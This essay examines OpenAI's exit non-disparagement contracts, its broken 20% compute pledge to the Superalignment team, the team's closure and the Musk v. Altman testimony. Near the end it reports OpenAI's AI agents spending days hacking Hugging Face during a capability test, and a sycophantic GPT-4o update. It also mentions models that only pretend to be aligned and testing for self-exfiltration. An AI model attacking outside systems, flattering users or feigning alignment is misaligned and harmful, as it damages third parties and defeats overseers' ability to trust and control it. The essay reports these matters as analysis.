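The contracts were secret, so people who had signed couldn't say so. Mowshowitz suggested that people who hadn't signed "like" a particular tweet to show they were free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post, turned this into a public list. It borrowed the idea from the warrant canary, a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for customers' data. If an order arrives, the company removes the statement, and readers can infer that it received one.

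In OpenAI's case, each former employee who says they are free to criticise the company makes the silence of the rest more conspicuous. Mowshowitz estimated that over 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, of whom five had publicly reported being released. He was most concerned about those who now evaluated or regulated AI, such as Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute, because the public needed to know whether they could criticise OpenAI.

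A former employee's silence was weak evidence that they were still bound, because elimination only works if most people who are free to speak do so. One man who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 explained that his release covered the ban on criticism but not the secrecy clause, so he had to ask the company for permission to say he had been released. Kelsey Piper wrote in the comments that the overwhelming majority of people who received a release had made no immediate public statement, and that this didn't surprise her.

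If the contracts had been the main reason former staff kept quiet, many should have spoken out once they were released. Some did, including the signatories of the June 2024 letter and 12 former employees who, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press, asked in April 2025 to take part in Musk's lawsuit. But most stayed quiet. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been released, thought that many didn't want to be associated with a controversy or weren't inclined to attack a former employer. Beth Barnes, who had signed one of the contracts and now ran research at METR, a group that tests AI models, said the threat of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She blamed ordinary confidentiality agreements, AI companies' informal power over people who work with them, and researchers' wish to seem neutral.

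If they are right, the 30% in the example is much too low even for people without a contract. With rates of 80% and 95%, one leaver's silence lowers the probability of serious problems only to 46%. Outsiders should not find the silence very reassuring, even now that the contracts have gone.

### Money and recruits

Mowshowitz predicted that OpenAI would raise money as easily as before. He argued that most large investors care about returns, and that a company that won't spend money on public goods may even appeal to them. He acknowledged that a company that hides things may have something expensive to hide, and that an investor who relies on Altman's word could lose everything. But he thought demand for the shares was overwhelming and would remain so as long as the technology impressed people.

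Hetzner (2024) reported that in September 2024, as more senior staff left OpenAI, the AI critic Gary Marcus called a $150 billion valuation of the company "absolutely insane" and told investors to ask what was going on. Within weeks OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation. By May 2026 it was worth more than ten times as much as when Mowshowitz wrote. Nobody can say what it would have been worth without the scandal, but any damage to its valuation was too small to see.

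Mowshowitz asked whether anyone would want to work for a company known to have done this and said that he would not, but he made no firm forecast about hiring. OpenAI had no visible trouble recruiting executives. Within months it had hired a finance chief, a product chief and a chief economist who had advised two US administrations.

Keeping researchers was harder. In early 2026, TechBriefly's *OpenAI loses safety and economics leads to rivals amid ChatGPT pivot* described further losses and complaints that research outside language models was short of resources. According to Panda's *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* (2026), Tworek, who had led work on reasoning models, left because his research plans didn't fit the company's priorities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, responded to such criticism by saying that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational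 research. These complaints resemble those of the safety staff, but they concern what the company chose to work on, not the exit contracts.

Nobody has published figures on how many safety researchers turned OpenAI down because of the contracts. When Brundage left in October 2024, he wrote that no AI company, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, but that people should still work at OpenAI if they took seriously their effect on its culture.

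## What insiders said about safety priorities and computing power

Jan Leike was the most senior member of OpenAI's safety staff to criticise the company publicly while the exit contracts were still in force. His explanation is only a few hundred words long, and Mowshowitz relies heavily on it.

### Leike's statement

Mowshowitz reprints the thread in full. Apart from thanking his colleagues and listing his team's achievements, Leike made five claims:

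- He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point.
- OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. His list of neglected areas included security, monitoring, alignment and the effects of AI on society.
- These problems are hard, and he was concerned that OpenAI was not on course to solve them.
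- His team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute.
- Over the past years, safety culture and processes had lost out to products.

Leike knew first-hand about the disagreement and the shortage of compute. His view of the company's priorities is a judgement, and almost all department heads think their departments deserve more. His last claim is the broadest and the hardest to check, because he didn't name any products, skipped safety tests or people he had argued with.

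Leike never mentioned Altman in his thread, so it is unclear whether he blamed Altman, the leadership as a whole or commercial pressure that any chief executive would have faced. Mowshowitz quotes Sigal Samuel of Vox, whom anonymous insiders told that safety-minded employees had lost faith in Altman. One described trust collapsing "like dominoes falling one by one". Kelsey Piper added that many of the people she spoke to were afraid of Altman himself, not only of losing their equity.

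Some colleagues disagreed with Leike. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, endorsed his closing appeal to staff to take AGI seriously, but not the rest of his thread.

### Altman and Brockman's reply

Altman first replied briefly that Leike was right and OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Mowshowitz thought this reply was about as graceful as possible. In their longer joint statement, Altman and Brockman pointed to OpenAI's work on releasing GPT-4 safely, its early calls for international governance and its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for managing the risks of new models. They expected future systems to act on users' behalf. They did not know when such systems would meet OpenAI's safety bar, and wrote that it was fine if meeting it delayed releases.

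A serious argument for this approach is that nobody has made a technology like AI safe before, so researchers can't predict everything that will go wrong. They learn more by releasing systems while failures still do little harm, watching how people use and abuse them, and correcting the next version. On this view, products are part of the safety work, and a team that studied only hypothetical superintelligence would have little to test its ideas on. Kahn took the statement to mean that OpenAI would focus much more on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe.

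But this approach works best for failures that people can see. In 2023 Leike told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that his team had to distinguish an AI system that wants to help from one that only pretends to. He said both "look exactly the same when we're looking". A company that releases the second kind may not discover the problem until the system can do real damage. Altman and Brockman promised research on "different timescales", but they didn't say who would do the long-term part now that the team was gone.

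Mowshowitz objected that Altman and Brockman's statement contained no new information and addressed none of Leike's concerns. He compared it to a diplomat's speeches in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, which logical analysis shows to have no content. He also had GPT-4o check the statement for anything that wasn't already public, and nothing turned up. That test proves less than he suggests, since a company can answer a critic of its policy by defending the policy it already has. But he is right that the statement did not address Leike's specific concerns. Altman and Brockman did not say whether Leike's team had lacked compute, whether OpenAI would spend more on the areas he listed, or whether product launches had taken priority over safety.

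### What OpenAI promised

Outsiders can come closest to checking the complaint about compute, because OpenAI had publicly promised a specific share. But it worded the promise in two ways. At the top of the announcement, OpenAI said it was starting a new team and dedicating 20% of its secured compute "to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the same 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

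Leike used both versions that summer. He told Daniel Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the compute would go to "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He was more precise with Wiblin, saying that the total included everything OpenAI had access to or had ordered, and that the 20% was for the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". If his team developed a promising method, another team better at running things on a large scale might use much of the compute.

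A year later, US senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI would honour the pledge (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI answered that it was doing so and had always meant the compute for safety work throughout the company. Altman posted on 1 August 2024 that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported.

Leike himself had said that the compute wasn't reserved for his team, which supports OpenAI's point. But safety work across the company is a much broader category than superintelligence alignment. It could include stopping people from misusing ChatGPT. In the announcement, OpenAI had said that it was already doing that work and that the new team's research would be in addition to it. If OpenAI can count that work towards the 20%, it could keep its promise without paying for any new research.

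Altman also left out the words "secured to date". This made the pledge sound like a fifth of all of OpenAI's computing power, when the company had promised only a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023. OpenAI gave no figures that would let anyone check either version.

### What the team received

Kahn's six sources said the team received a share of OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but the sources said higher-ups routinely turned the team down. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

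Five of the sources said the problems grew worse after the board crisis, but the sixth disagreed and said the team had faced them from the beginning. If the five are right, the team may have suffered because of Sutskever's attempt to remove Altman. By the sixth source's account, OpenAI was already failing to keep its promise while Sutskever was still chief scientist and on the board.

The New Yorker's 2026 investigation gives some support to the sixth source. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to four people who had worked on or closely with the team. They put its resources at 1% to 2% of the company's compute, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

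The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but its denial, as Mowshowitz quotes it, does not cover the 1–2% figure. The New Yorker's four sources may overlap with Kahn's six, so there may be fewer than ten sources in total.

### Comparing 20% with 1–2%

The 20% pledge and the 1–2% figure, which Tech Brew puts side by side in its summary of the investigation, are percentages of different totals. The pledge was a fifth of a fixed amount, whereas the 1–2% is a share of the company's compute while the team existed, and that total was growing. Comparing the two percentages therefore doesn't establish that the team got a tenth or a twentieth of what OpenAI had promised.

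OpenAI also never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or very little until a large final instalment.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its capacity doubled every year. The table shows how much compute each reading would give, with the share of that year's total capacity in brackets.

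| Year | Total capacity | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | Most in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 17 (2.1%) |

Zack Stein-Perlman, a commenter quoted in "Exodus", wondered why people thought the commitment was big. He pointed out that even on the most generous reading, alignment research would get only 2.5% of OpenAI's capacity by the fourth year. Leike had told Wiblin that the better comparison was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and that the increase was much more than threefold.

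The team lasted about ten months, during which capacity in this example would have grown from 100 units towards 200. A share of 1–2% would therefore have been between one and four units. That is at most a fifth of the amount promised on the generous reading, and it also falls short of five units a year. But in the fourth year, 2% would have been 16 units, most of what even the generous reading requires.

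Only the reading in the last column fits what the team reportedly received. OpenAI could still keep its promise under that reading, because the four years run until July 2027. But Murati's reported remark makes it hard to believe that the company was saving the compute for later, and it closed the team long before any final allocation was due.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pledge when OpenAI made it, calling it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower" in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*. By April 2026 he was writing under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake". He accused OpenAI and Altman of trying to make people forget a valuable promise that others had relied on and that the company had "massively broken". He was especially angry that OpenAI had volunteered the promise, let people act on it and then told them it was never realistic. Leike's comment to The New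 Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool" supports his claim that others relied on the promise.

It is fair to call the pledge, as most people understood it, "broken", but "always fake" is harder to justify. The team had staff and published research, and Leike evidently believed in it. Murati's remark, if the report is accurate, shows what one executive thought after the promise had run into trouble, not what Altman intended when OpenAI made it.

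### The case for closing the team

A company can have good reasons to close a team even if it has treated that team badly. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the safety researchers from their colleagues might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Engineers may treat safety as somebody else's job if a separate team handles it, whereas a safety researcher who works beside them can influence a model as they build it.

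The Information also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. The new structure appeared to give Altman more power, and the new safety committee that would advise the board consisted of Altman and three other directors, who together made up half of it. Dispersed researchers also have no leader of their own to argue for their compute, which even a team with two senior leaders had failed to get.

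Other people doubted the team's methods. Gallabytes, a commenter in "Exodus", called "superalignment" and "weak to strong generalization" (using weaker models to supervise stronger ones) "terrible frames" for controlling AI, and was happy to see the resources go elsewhere. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He praised the pledge in 2023 but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, and he wrote in "Exodus" that he didn't expect such methods to work on a future "GPT-9".

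The main difficulty, which Filan raised with Leike, was that an automated researcher clever enough to solve alignment would have to be creative, make plans and understand how AI systems go wrong, so it might already be dangerous. Leike replied that people could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting experiments to follow a finished paper, so it would not need long-term goals. They could also test whether it could do dangerous things, such as copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helped.

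He accepted that nobody knew whether useful or dangerous abilities would come first, and called this an empirical question. His reply is fair but incomplete, because somebody still has to decide how the small tasks fit together. These doubts would have justified changing the plan or testing it harder, but they are a poor reason for refusing the team the compute it needed for those tests.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people was remote. He wrote that it could not be urgent while nobody had even "a hint of a design" for a machine that could outsmart a house cat. He compared the urgency to worrying in 1925 about how to control jet airliners. He thought language models were very good at storing and retrieving knowledge, but he distinguished this from real intelligence.

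That argument for waiting is much weaker now. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #16* that by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. Such a model can do serious harm through computers even if, as LeCun could still say, it lacks a cat's understanding of the physical world, so controlling it is already a problem.

The journalist Timothy Lee, who wasn't worried about existential risk, asked whether Altman had decided that AI wasn't dangerous, or that the team had the wrong approach or was badly managed. Altman came closest to answering two years later, when he told The New Yorker, according to Tech Brew, that much of traditional AI safety didn't suit his "vibes", though he still expected OpenAI to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

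### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Former insiders testified in Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026. Rosie Campbell of the AGI Readiness team said she had seen OpenAI become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. Sutskever, who could hardly be neutral about the Superalignment team because he had led it, said it had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", WIRED reported.

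More of the testimony concerned Altman's candour. Sutskever confirmed that his memo to the board had accused Altman of pitting executives against one another (Associated Press, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout*, 2026). Murati testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). Her evidence is useful because she was not in the safety camp and, according to The New Yorker, had told Leike to drop the matter of the 20%. However, she and Sutskever had both since founded competing companies.

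Altman denied the accusations. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so." He blamed misunderstandings for the conflict with the directors and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

OpenAI won Elon Musk's lawsuit without a ruling on the merits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported, so they had little reason to examine how OpenAI had treated its safety teams. The advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

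### The next generation of models

Leike warned that OpenAI wasn't preparing properly for the "next generations of models". Mowshowitz took this to mean GPT-5 and concluded that the problem was "likely an issue no later than 2025". He thought even an investor who cared only about money should worry, because OpenAI was losing the people who made its models do what it wanted just as it was about to need them.

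OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so Mowshowitz was right about when the next generation would arrive. In April of that year, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users excessively. This was a fairly mild alignment failure, which OpenAI reversed within days. Mowshowitz's forecast of trouble was vague enough that almost any fault would have fit it.

Much more serious trouble came in July 2026. According to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general, OpenAI's AI agents spent days hacking the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their abilities. In August, METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour. The hacking is much closer to the loss of control that Mowshowitz feared, though it came later than he predicted. Nobody can know whether the Superalignment team would have prevented it, even with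 all the compute OpenAI had promised.

Altman responded, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes, that it was "a good time to slow down" and that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. Alignment and monitoring had both been on Leike's list in May 2024. Altman was also now accepting the kind of delay he and Brockman had said they would tolerate. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI had trained its models so hard on long, independent tasks that their misbehaviour became too obvious to ignore. If so, the company did learn about safety from real systems, as Altman and Brockman had proposed, but only after another company had been hacked.
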